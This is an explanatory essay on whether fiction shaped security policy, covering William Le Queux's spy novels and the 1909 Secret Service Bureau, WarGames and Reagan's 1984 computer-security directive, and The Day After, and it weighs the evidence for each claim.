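# Films and fictional scenarios that changed national security policy

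## What it means to say that a story changed policy

Officials, journalists and historians have credited a number of films, novels and simulated crises with changing national security policy. The best-known cases are American and fall between 1983 and 2003. In the most famous, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and signed a directive on computer security the following year. Older cases come from Britain, where novelists wrote about German spies and German landings in the decade before the First World War. The strongest claims are that a policy would not exist without the story, and the weakest are only that the story pleased someone who had already made up his mind.

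A fictional scenario is an invented sequence of events that shows how a threat might unfold. Most are written to entertain, and any effect on government is incidental, but some authors write fiction to persuade. *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025) recounts that George Chesney, a British army officer, wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), about a German conquest of Britain, to get readers to volunteer as reservists. Recruitment stayed dismal. Few people now cite Chesney's failure, and such omissions lead to survivorship bias, in which people judge how often something works from the successes they remember. A tabletop exercise has participants instead of an ordinary audience. They play officials and decide what to do as an invented crisis reaches them in stages, and many of them are, or recently were, officials themselves. An exercise also usually leaves a list of who took part,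 whereas a historian studying a film's influence has to find out whether the president watched it.

In the United States, the president sets security policy for the executive branch with advice from the National Security Council. Congress created the council in 1947, and its members include the president, the secretaries of state and defense, and other senior officials. The council's staff gathers proposals from the departments, debates them, and may turn the result into a written order called a presidential directive, known under Reagan as a National Security Decision Directive. The president can use a directive to tell departments what to do, but only Congress can appropriate money or make something a crime. A story might therefore lead a president to ask a question at a meeting, or to sign an order, without changing the budget or the law.

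### Necessary cause, trigger, reinforcement

Suppose a president watches a thriller in which terrorists poison a city's reservoir. Two days later he asks his national security adviser whether it could happen. Eight months after that he signs a directive on protecting water supplies, and the adviser later recounts the conversation in her memoirs.

The anecdote is true, and it is compatible with at least three histories. In the first, no agency had thought about reservoirs, nobody was lobbying about them, and no real incident was about to raise the subject. The film was then a necessary cause, because the government would not have adopted the policy without it. In the second, a draft had sat in a department for two years, and the adviser sent it up because the president had finally shown an interest. Without the film, the same directive would have come later. That makes the film a trigger,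 because it set the moment or the speed of a policy whose other causes were already in place. In the third, the president had campaigned on water security and had ordered a review that spring, so the directive would have come out on the same day whatever he watched on Saturday. The film was then reinforcement, meaning that it strengthened a belief he already held.

The Monday conversation is the same in each of these cases, so they can be told apart only by what else was in the files, which a good anecdote tends to leave out. To show that a story was a necessary cause, one has to argue that nothing else would have had the same effect, which is close to impossible for a threat that many people were already discussing. A claim that the story was a trigger is easier to support, but it is incomplete without an estimate of how much later the policy would otherwise have come, because bringing a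 policy forward by a month is not much of an achievement, while ten years might be.

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of why triggers exist. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Problems gain and lose attention. Specialists develop proposals, often for years, with no particular crisis in mind. The political mood shifts with elections, changes of personnel and public pressure. When a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and advocates who have kept a proposal ready push it through.

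A story can draw a good deal of attention to a problem by making it vivid, and it can have some effect on the political mood, but it rarely supplies a workable proposal. If Kingdon is right, most stories that appear to have changed policy should turn out to be triggers that drew attention to a problem after specialists had already worked out a proposal.

### Four checks

Four questions help to sort one kind of claim from another.

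- Did the decision-maker see the story? Large sales or a big television audience do not settle this.
- Did work on the policy begin only afterwards?
- Does the story turn up in records from the time, such as minutes, letters or diaries? Memoirs and interviews decades later count for less.
- What other causes were present, and would they have been enough?

Timing alone can refute a claim that a story changed policy. In Erskine Childers's novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen uncover German preparations to invade England, and in a postscript Childers welcomed new British defence measures as though his book had brought them about. But *In the Service of Empire*, Moran and Johnson's study of British spy thrillers, reports that the Admiralty had announced its new North Sea naval base weeks before the book went to press. The novel did have a smaller, documented effect. After pressure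 from members of Parliament, the head of the Admiralty asked naval intelligence whether the invasion in the book was feasible, and naval intelligence concluded that it was not.

### William Le Queux and the committee of 1909

The case of William Le Queux is harder and unusually well documented. He was among the best-paid novelists in Britain at the time and liked to present himself as a spymaster. In March 1906 the *Daily Mail* began to serialise his *The Invasion of 1910*, in which German agents wreck the railways and a German army marches on London. His collaborator was Lord Roberts, the country's most admired soldier, who wanted compulsory military service. The serial added 80,000 to the paper's circulation. Many histories repeat that the paper's owner rerouted the invaders through towns where he could sell more copies. Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare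 Fiction, 1871–1914*, traces the anecdote to a Fleet Street memoir of 1951, whose author did not explain how he had heard it.

*Spies of the Kaiser* followed three years later. On 27 February 1909 the *Weekly News*, which was about to serialise it, offered readers £10 for accounts of their encounters with foreign spies. The first episode ran on 13 March. On 25 March a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main defence planning body, was instructed to examine foreign espionage in Britain. By October the country had a Secret Service Bureau with a staff of two officers. They later became the first heads of MI5 and MI6, according to Christopher Andrew's *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*.

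The dates look like cause and effect, and the evidence given to the sub-committee makes the connection look closer. Its main witness on espionage was Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section and, according to Smith's *Six*, was a friend of Le Queux. Edmonds described an extensive spy network, though he admitted that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case to him and that he had no direct evidence of German plans for sabotage. His catalogue listed 5 suspicious cases for 1907, 47 for 1908 and 24 for the first three months of 1909.

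Moran and Johnson found that Le Queux, described as a well-known author, had supplied five of those 24. One concerned a cyclist who swore in German when Le Queux's car nearly ran him over, and another concerned a Portsmouth hairdresser interested in naval gossip. Le Queux also forwarded to Edmonds the many letters he received from readers, which Morrison considers essential to a file that was otherwise very thin. Other entries were no better. Hiley (1985), in *The Failure of British Counter-Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914*, notes one whose only source was an article in the *Morning Post*. Lord Esher, a member of the sub-committee, called Edmonds "a silly witness from the War Office". Yet in July the sub-committee reported that the evidence left no doubt that an extensive system of German espionage existed.

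Among the men who made the decision, Edmonds plainly knew the stories. Hiley finds that Richard Haldane, the war secretary, who chaired the sub-committee, was apparently shown Le Queux's file of reports and returned it without comment.

The claim is much weaker on timing, because officials already had a policy ready. Andrew records that the War Office set up a counter-espionage section in 1903, and according to Smith, the section was drafting plans by 1905 for a secret service in a European war. Hiley dates the beginning of modern British counter-espionage to April 1907, when a conference of army and navy officials called for stronger laws against spying and for an inquiry into police surveillance of foreigners. Those proposals were what remained of a package that War Office intelligence had been promoting since an invasion scare in 1888. The 1909 sub-committee received a complete draft bill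 to toughen the Official Secrets Act, and Parliament passed an amended version of the bill two years later.

The minutes survive in the National Archives as the Committee of Imperial Defence's *Foreign Espionage in the United Kingdom* (1909), and they mention Le Queux, though not by name. Most claims that a story changed policy have less documentary support. But the minutes also undermine the best version of the story, in Knightley's (1993) newspaper article *Early secret agents*, which says Le Queux gave Edmonds a list of fictional cases that changed the sub-committee's mood. Haldane, the chairman, had made up his mind before he had the list. He said at the first meeting, on 30 March, that it was "quite clear" that Germans were conducting a great deal of reconnaissance, and the catalogue of cases is dated 13 April.

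It is unclear why Haldane changed his mind. In July 1908 he told the Commons that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large spy network. *Alleged foreign espionage* (1908), from Hansard, the official record of debates, shows that the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told members the same month that he saw no need for new legislation. Morrison attributes the change to politics. In a letter that Morrison dates to 1909, Haldane called the spy stories reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous" but worried about the nervousness behind them. If the public thought Britain defenceless, it might not let the government send its new expeditionary force abroad in a war. On this reading, the campaign influenced a minister who did not believe it. However, Haldane's letter blamed Lord Roberts's speeches rather than any novel, and Hiley thinks it impossible to date Haldane's change of heart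 with any accuracy.

There were many other causes. Germany had announced faster naval shipbuilding in late 1908. Hiley's *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* describes a group led by the military correspondent of *The Times* that was already lobbying in June 1907 for an inquiry into a German attack. Edmonds and his superior had been pressing for action, and Edmonds wanted money for his section. On 17 March 1909, less than a fortnight before the sub-committee first met, Haldane attended an army exercise at Hastings with much the same plot, in which imaginary German spies had blown up the railway bridges. The sub-committee also had a motive unrelated to spy mania. It judged Britain's intelligence on German ports defective and wanted an intermediary so that officials need not deal directly with paid informers.

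All this rules out, or nearly rules out, Le Queux's stories as a necessary cause. Moran and Johnson themselves make what amounts to a trigger claim, that without Le Queux the authorities might have taken months or perhaps years longer to act. That seems about right, though they do not show how they estimated the delay. Their suggestion that he could be called the father of British intelligence goes well beyond that claim. Melby argues in *Expert opinion and public pressure* that invasion stories had many readers but little political influence, and elsewhere that people read them largely as entertaining spectacle. He may well be right about the readers, but Haldane was reacting to what he supposed the public believed, so it hardly mattered whether readers were frightened or entertained.

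Le Queux overestimated the number of German spies in Britain, which he put at more than 5,000. Morrison, relying on Thomas Boghardt's research in German records, reports that before 1911 Germany had only a handful of reluctant informants there, whose job had been to watch French shipping. Morrison adds that the German spymaster Gustav Steinhauer later had to recruit criminals because hardly any German residents would help. Moran and Johnson put Steinhauer's ring at no more than 20 poorly trained agents. Andrew nevertheless regards the naval spies whom the Bureau eventually uncovered as a significant threat, though he holds that most of the spies who had alarmed Whitehall in 1909 were imaginary. Hiley examines Steinhauer's pre-war agents in *Spying for the Kaiser*.

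The Bureau nonetheless began by looking for the spy network that the novels described. Vernon Kell, the head of its domestic section, thought that its most important cases in the first six months included two Germans suspected because they drove regularly to the coast, and another suspected because of the way he held his reins. The amended Official Secrets Act of 1911 allowed a court to convict on a suspect's conduct or known character, without proof of any particular harmful act. In July of that year, according to his diary, Kell spent a day interviewing a Miss Solari, who had written to the *Daily Mail* that spies had overrun the whole east coast, but he noted that she "had no definite information."

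## WarGames and the 1984 directive on computer security

The case for *WarGames* starts with stronger evidence than the case for Le Queux, because the decision-maker certainly saw the story. The film opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. Its hero, David Lightman, is a bright, bored teenager who looks for unreleased video games by having his home computer dial telephone numbers until another computer answers. One that answers belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks. When Lightman starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War, NORAD officers believe that Soviet missiles are coming, and the computer later attempts a real launch before it determines that nobody can win.

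The account that most people now repeat comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). Kaplan writes that Reagan watched the film on 4 June at Camp David, the presidential retreat. On Wednesday 8 June he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss coming arms talks with the Soviet Union. At one point he put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey said he would look into it, and a week later he told the president that the problem was "much worse than you think". By Kaplan's account, the question set off a series of memos and studies across the departments that ended 15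 months later, on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first national policy on computer security.

Others have made large claims based on this account. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the film as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington, but it relies on Kaplan for the White House meeting and so doesn't independently confirm it. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, credits the film with persuading both superpowers to take more of their systems offline, but offers no evidence.

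### What the papers of June 1983 confirm

The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), an official log of his movements and meetings, confirms that the Reagans watched "War Games" at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, two days after they watched *Return of the Jedi*. In *Diary Entry* (1983), his own diary for the long weekend, Reagan wrote about horse rides, a thunderstorm and a steak cooked directly on hot coals, but did not mention the film. He left out the other films he saw that weekend too, so the omission means little.

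Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway shortly before the release and signalling that he would call her.

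The meeting of 8 June also took place much as Kaplan describes it. The Reagan Library's *Presidential Briefing Papers* (1983) for that day include a memo naming the 16 members of Congress who came, seven senators and nine representatives. Vessey was on the list of planned participants, and a photographer's log from the Reagan Library (1983) places him in the Cabinet Room. The agenda covered a recent economic summit and the new American position in the arms talks, which Reagan was about to announce in the Rose Garden. None of these papers mentions a film.

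The earliest published version of the anecdote seems to be in Lou Cannon's *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), eight years after the event. Cannon had covered Reagan for more than 25 years and, according to the White House log, spoke to him by telephone the day before the screening. He describes Reagan putting his cue cards aside and his face lighting up as he told the plot to several Democratic congressmen. They had backed the MX, a new nuclear missile, in exchange for his promise to pursue arms control. "I don't understand these computers very well, but this young man obviously did," Reagan told them. Cannon used the story to show that Reagan was more comfortable with films than with briefing books, whereas Kaplan presented it as the origin of a policy.

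They also disagree about the day. Cannon puts the meeting two days after the screening, which would be Monday 6 June, but the White House log shows no arms-control meeting with members of Congress that day. It shows one with House members on Tuesday. According to the Reagan Library's *Presidential Briefing Papers* (1983) for 7 June, the guests would include the leaders of a "swing" bloc whose members had voted for the missile after the administration agreed to keep pursuing arms negotiations. That fits Cannon's description better than Wednesday's meeting of congressional leaders does. Vessey was due at both meetings, and Reagan may have told the story twice.

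Vessey's answer is harder to date. On 15 June, a week after 8 June, Reagan spent the morning in Albuquerque and flew home for a meeting, but Vessey is not among the attendees listed in the log. The National Security Council met the next day, so Vessey could easily have replied then.

These small discrepancies do not discredit the story, but the papers confirm only its setting. The question and the reply come from Kaplan's sources, which he describes as interviews with participants and Reagan Library documents, without separating what came from which. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with the Reagans, remembers the famous line differently. He says nobody spoke when the film ended until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor answered that it could and that he had done it himself, meaning he had once worked a payphone with the ring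 top of a drinks can, as Lightman does. Perhaps both Reagans asked the question within four days of each other, or three decades of retelling may have moved the line from one of them to the other.

### What the directive ordered

Reagan began NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), by stating that computers and telecommunications were merging and that both were "highly susceptible to interception". He wrote that foreign nations already exploited these systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. He added that individually harmless pieces of information could reveal secrets once an adversary had collected enough of them. The policy therefore covered some unclassified information as well as classified files.

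The directive created a steering group, chaired by the president's national security adviser, to oversee this work. Its other members were the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, the attorney general, the budget director and the director of central intelligence. An interagency committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, worked under the group and wrote the detailed policies. Each member of the steering group had a voting representative on the committee, as did 14 other departments, services and agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Marine Corps.

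The provision that later caused the most trouble concerned the National Security Agency (NSA), whose main business was intercepting foreign communications. The secretary of defense was already responsible for the security of government communications, and the directive made him responsible for computers too. Under him, the director of the NSA became "national manager" for both. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve all security standards and equipment, prescribe minimum standards, and review departments' security programmes and budgets every year. The agency also housed the committee's secretariat and supplied its core staff.

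The national manager could not inspect another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head. The government was only to encourage and advise private companies and, where appropriate, assist them. Kaplan's summary goes well beyond the text in saying that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including business and personal ones.

Only part of the policy resembles the film. The new bodies were to start with computers connected to telecommunications lines, the weakness Lightman exploits. But the main adversary in the directive is a foreign intelligence service secretly reading American data. Reagan did not mention teenage hackers or accidental war in the directive.

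The difference makes sense given who wrote the directive. Vessey had passed the president's question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense and former NSA analyst, whom Kaplan names as the directive's main author. Kaplan explains that Latham could answer quickly because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. The directive gave his old agency its new authority and made the holder of his own post chairman of the interagency committee. Nothing in *WarGames* suggested either arrangement. This is close to what Kingdon's theory would predict, with a president suddenly interested in a problem and a specialist who already had firm views about the solution.

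### The warnings before the film

Specialists had been worried for at least 16 years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, wrote the paper *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*. The Defense Department was about to build the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet that would link its laboratories and contractors. As Kaplan summarises the paper, Ware did not object to the network's aims, but he pointed out that a computer many people could reach from unprotected places was harder to protect than one in a locked room. Anyone with the right skills could get in and browse both secret and unclassified files.

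Seven years before *WarGames* was released, President Gerald Ford had acted on a related problem, the security of private communications, and had given the NSA a part in addressing it. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a top-secret order of 1 September 1976, which became public only in 2011. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that Ford was concerned about Soviet interception of private American communications, including those of defence contractors. Much telephone traffic then travelled by microwave radio, which an eavesdropper with a suitable antenna could pick up. Ford ordered better protection for contractors that handled sensitive information, and told officials to plan, with the NSA's participation, how to shield private microwave links in general.

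President Jimmy Carter followed in 1977 with Presidential Directive 24 (PD-24), also on the protection of telecommunications. NSDD-145 orders that efforts and programmes begun under PD-24 "shall be continued" where they support the new policy, and it requires the budget director to bring existing circulars on the subject into line. These clauses show that NSDD-145 built on earlier policy rather than starting from scratch because of a film.

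The 1976 order limits what WarGames can have caused. Kaplan writes that the screening brought Ware's concerns into high policy-making circles for the first time. He may be right about intruders in computers, since the order dealt with people listening to telephone calls, but he is wrong by at least seven years if he means the security of electronic information in general. The 1984 directive extended an existing policy from communications to computers and gave the NSA a bigger role. The growing use of computers connected to telephone lines also encouraged this change.

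Ware, one of the specialists, had advised the film's writers, Lasker and Parkes. They wanted to know whether their plot was plausible, since they assumed that the military kept its computers off the public telephone network. Lasker, who lived a few blocks from RAND, got in touch, and Ware invited the pair to his office. Ware had helped to design the software for NORAD's computer. He told them that it was officially closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends, and anyone who dialled the right number could get in. The writers went ahead with the plot. Ware had been giving the Defense Department the same warning since the 1960s, and it finally reached the president through the film. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, has named this route "the WarGames effect".

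Ware was also a longtime friend of Latham's and had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board, and Kaplan says the friendship was why Latham knew of the danger early. So when the Pentagon confirmed that the film was realistic, it was relying partly on what Ware had told both the screenwriters and Latham, who checked their work. Latham also had separate evidence from what the NSA was doing to other countries. Still, the exchange between Reagan and Vessey looks more like an expert's warning reaching the president through a film, after ordinary channels had failed, than like a film alerting officials who were unaware of the danger.

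### Teenage hackers and the criminal law

Congress took up computer security separately, and there real events competed with the film for attention. A group of young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee had been using modems to explore other people's systems, mostly looking for games. They called themselves the 414s, after the city's area code and in imitation of local gangs named for numbered streets. As Kalat recounts in *Nervous System*, they needed only modest skills, because many administrators had never changed the passwords printed in the manual.

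On 9 May 1983 an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was working from home when a stranger who had logged on as "DEMO" began sending him messages asking what games the system had. On 3 June, the day *WarGames* opened, members of the stranger's group got into a computer at the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where both the user name and the password were "test". While trying to erase the record of their visit, they accidentally deleted payment records, causing an estimated $1,500 in damage. The hospital called the FBI, which planted a *Star Trek* game on the system and traced the intruders to their homes when they came back to play it.

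The Los Alamos break-in came almost four weeks before the film's release, so the film cannot have inspired it, and the FBI would have had its case without the film. Prosecutors had no law that plainly covered what the 414s had done, so they had to stretch existing offences to fit.

On 26 September 1983 one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified about computer crime to the House Committee on Science and Technology. Patrick, a fan of *WarGames*, had an immunity deal. The committee also heard that day from the Los Alamos official whose security he had bypassed. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that legislators watched clips from the film at key hearings and that it was described in the debate as a realistic picture of the threat.

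Kalat counts six bills that followed the hearings. None passed on its own, but their ideas went into the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984, which contained what Bankston calls the first federal laws against hacking. Congress amended those provisions in 1986 to create the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which made it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one had. The act is still the main federal law against hacking.

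Bankston regards this legislation as a direct response to *WarGames*. The clips screened at hearings show that the film gave legislators a common picture of the offence, which was useful when most people had never used a modem. But the committees had already decided to hold those hearings, so the clips are not evidence that the film put the subject on the agenda. The 414s' intrusion at a nuclear weapons laboratory was real and exposed a gap in the law, and the group also provided a witness. The film probably made their story more newsworthy, and their story made the film look less far-fetched, so the separate effect of each is hard to measure. For the criminal law, the evidence fits the view that the film reinforced existing concern better than the view that it prompted the legislation.

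### How Congress cut back the NSA's role

While some members of Congress were using the film to explain hacking, others objected to the policy that Reagan's question had supposedly produced. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat known for defending civil liberties, did not want an agency built to spy on foreigners to run the security of American computers. He especially opposed granting it that power through a classified presidential order.

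*Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, describes a second, later directive from the national security adviser John Poindexter that extended the NSA's authority to computer systems outside government. This may explain why later accounts say that NSDD-145 gave the agency authority over private computers, although its text does not.

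Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act confirmed that a civilian body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was responsible for the security of unclassified, non-military government computers, and it limited the NSA to providing technical assistance in that area. The most contested provision of Reagan's directive therefore lasted about three years. Even if the film prompted the directive, the eventual policy was a compromise between Latham's draft and Brooks's objections, and neither man had taken his position from *WarGames*.

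### Weinberg's dissent and the case for a trigger

The most direct challenge to the film's influence comes from Weinberg, who regularly joined the Reagans for film nights at Camp David and later wrote a book about them. In the oral history, he responds to suggestions that films shaped Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons by saying "that's just not true". He argues that Reagan watched films to be entertained and had formed his opinions on those subjects well before any of the Camp David screenings.

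Weinberg has given *WarGames* more credit elsewhere. In a 2018 opinion article for The Washington Times, he called it the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in office, and wrote that it weighed on the president long after the screening. He reconciles the two positions by saying that the film reinforced Reagan's existing belief that nuclear weapons might go off by accident. Weinberg says this belief was why Reagan so firmly supported missile defence.

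This is good evidence that *WarGames* did not change Reagan's mind, but it has little bearing on NSDD-145, which Weinberg does not discuss. A president can start a policy review with an idle question, without changing his mind. If Weinberg is right about what troubled the president, Reagan may have been asking about accidental war, and Latham, whose career had been in communications and intelligence, answered a question about data security. Kaplan directly quotes Reagan only as asking, "Could something like this really happen?" The follow-up about breaking into sensitive computers appears without quotation marks and may be Kaplan's paraphrase or interpretation.

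*WarGames* is much more plausible as a trigger for the 1984 directive than as a necessary cause of it. Ware had described the danger in 1967, Ford and Carter had issued orders on a related problem, Latham already held the views that went into the draft, and the 414s had broken into computers at Los Alamos before the film opened. But Reagan met with Vessey four days after seeing the film, and Vessey's staff had an expert ready to answer the president's question. The evidence is weaker for the 15 months between that meeting and the directive. Kaplan refers to memos and studies that followed from the question, but his article quotes none of them. A June 1983 memo asking Latham's office to look into the question would strengthen the case more than later interviews could. Without one, the drafting may have owed as much to the 414s and the September hearings as to anything Reagan asked.

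Kaplan does not estimate how long the directive would have taken without the film. The 414s' break-ins would have come to light in the summer of 1983 anyway, and Congress would probably have held hearings on them. The White House probably would not have ignored the subject for long after that, particularly with Latham and the NSA both keen to act. A reasonable guess is that Reagan's question brought the policy forward by some months, or at most a year or two.

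## The Day After and Reagan's thinking on nuclear war

Four months after seeing *WarGames*, Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David, another film about nuclear war, which the American television network ABC was due to broadcast on 20 November 1983. Admirers of the film say it persuaded Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, softened his policy towards Moscow, and so led to the missile treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. This claim is much larger than the one about computer security because it concerns what the president believed. It also contradicts Weinberg's denial that films shaped Reagan's policy on such matters.

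### A nuclear war in Kansas

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome* (1979), a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans rather than to a president in his bunker. The film takes place in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, close to missile silos. A crisis in Germany worsens in the background until American missiles launch from the farmland and Soviet missiles arrive minutes later. A surgeon who is dying himself treats other dying people. A farming family that had been preparing for a daughter's wedding hides in the basement. The government later advises farmers to scrape several inches of contaminated soil off their fields. RAND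 later borrowed the film's title for a series of tabletop exercises.

The makers called the film apolitical. They turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, and they cut a reference to the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. But the writer, Edward Hume, had relied on books that favoured disarmament or emphasised the destruction a nuclear war would cause. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Meyer was referring to official assurances that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Thomas Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, had said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

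Activists and conservatives both expected the film to have a large effect. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and hoped to recruit viewers who had never thought about the issue. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The usual estimate of the audience is 100 million people. The ratings company Nielsen put it at 46 percent of American homes with a television, and 62 percent of those with a set switched on.

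ABC followed the film with a live discussion hosted by Ted Koppel. Secretary of State George Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that American policy had been based on that view for decades. The panel included the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, the writer Elie Wiesel and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and complained about making policy "by scaring ourselves to death". Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, each worried about who had more matches. Overpeck notes that the studio audience was calm and well informed, and that several people had taken notes.

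### Measuring the effect on viewers

Because ABC announced the date well in advance, social scientists could question people before and after the broadcast, which is rarely possible with a film. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys on the night itself, before and after the film, and looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found that the film neither transformed opinions on weapons or nuclear war nor started a new anti-nuclear campaign. To their surprise, it helped Reagan, as people rallied round the president. They also put the audience at "over 80 million", so the familiar figure of 100 million is probably imprecise.

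A survey on the evening of the broadcast can detect only an immediate reaction. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They reported substantial changes on questions missing from most opinion polls. Respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film. Many of these effects also appeared among people who had not watched, which suggests that the weeks of publicity and controversy contributed.

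The psychologist Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research and cited more than a dozen reports that the film had no effect on what people wanted the government to do. The samples ranged from national surveys to single classrooms, and researchers questioned people anywhere from minutes to months after the broadcast. In one of the studies, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made people more pessimistic about matters such as shelter, medical care and food after an attack, and that less-educated viewers in particular thought and worried more about nuclear war. Attitudes to arms control and defence spending stayed essentially the same. The increased attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

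The researchers disagree on some points. Fiske reports no change in the perceived likelihood of war or in people's sense of political influence, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak report changes in both, even though Fiske drew on earlier papers by the same pair. Fiske also says there was no flood of calls to the White House, but Overpeck reports that the switchboard needed a day to count them. The results on policy preferences are consistent, which Fiske explains by noting that about 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze that bound both superpowers and that the film did not argue for any particular policy. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds in survey data that the public's sense of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the film aired.

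Both activists and conservatives had overestimated the film's effect on public opinion. Support for a nuclear freeze did not rise in a George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites, and the telephone lines set up to comfort distressed viewers received few calls. Even the media scholar David Craig, whose book on the film credits it with helping to end the Cold War, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that it caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion. If the film changed American policy, it probably did so by affecting Reagan.

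### What Reagan wrote on 10 October

Reagan watched a tape of the film on the morning of 10 October, almost six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in his diary that day that it showed Lawrence "wiped out in a nuclear war with Russia" and that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He added that ABC had sold none of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", but his own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

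Reagan's distress seems genuine, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it in a diary. But the lesson he drew was the need for deterrence, which was already his policy. Deterrence means keeping enough weapons that an enemy dares not attack, and it was his administration's main argument for building more. He did not write that he had once thought a nuclear war winnable, or that he now saw the Soviet Union differently.

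In a radio address on 17 April 1982, nearly 18 months before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Later writers nonetheless often say the film changed his mind. An opinion article in Jewish World Review says he "shifted his own views on whether nuclear war was winnable" after watching it, and *The Day After a Nuclear War* (2017), a podcast episode from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, credits it with changing his views on nuclear weapons policy. Some of his appointees talked about surviving or winning a nuclear war, and these later accounts may have attributed the appointees' opinions to him.

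Reagan mentioned the film again in his entry for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, and wrote that Shultz would appear on ABC right after it aired. He wrote, "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda but we're going to take it over," and added that the administration would say the film showed why it must keep doing what it was doing. Reagan probably would not have described the film that way if it had converted him.

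The plan to use the film to the administration's advantage had been under discussion for at least two weeks. The Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised folder from presidential adviser Edwin Meese's files, contains a memo of 3 November from Kevin Hopkins, a White House official who had just seen the film. He found it powerful, expected it to have a significant effect on public opinion, and suggested that Reagan give a five-minute televised address immediately before it. In his attached draft, Reagan would say that everything in the film could happen even with a nuclear freeze, since both sides would keep thousands of warheads. Hopkins also drafted an article advising conservatives not to attack ABC, quibble about the film's quality or deny that nuclear war was possible. He wanted them to accept that a nuclear war could not be won and to argue about how to prevent one.

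The address before the film did not go ahead, but the White House took the same approach with people who telephoned that night. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (2019) include the script for the volunteers who answered. They were to tell callers that nothing was more important to the president than preventing nuclear war, and then ask whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of weapons. Two days later Reagan called the film well handled but said that "it didn't say anything we didn't already know", as Overpeck reports.

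These papers show that the film influenced how the White House talked about nuclear weapons that month. As with Haldane and the spy stories of 1909, officials were responding to how they expected the public to feel, and the surveys suggest that they overestimated the public's reaction.

### The Reagan reversal

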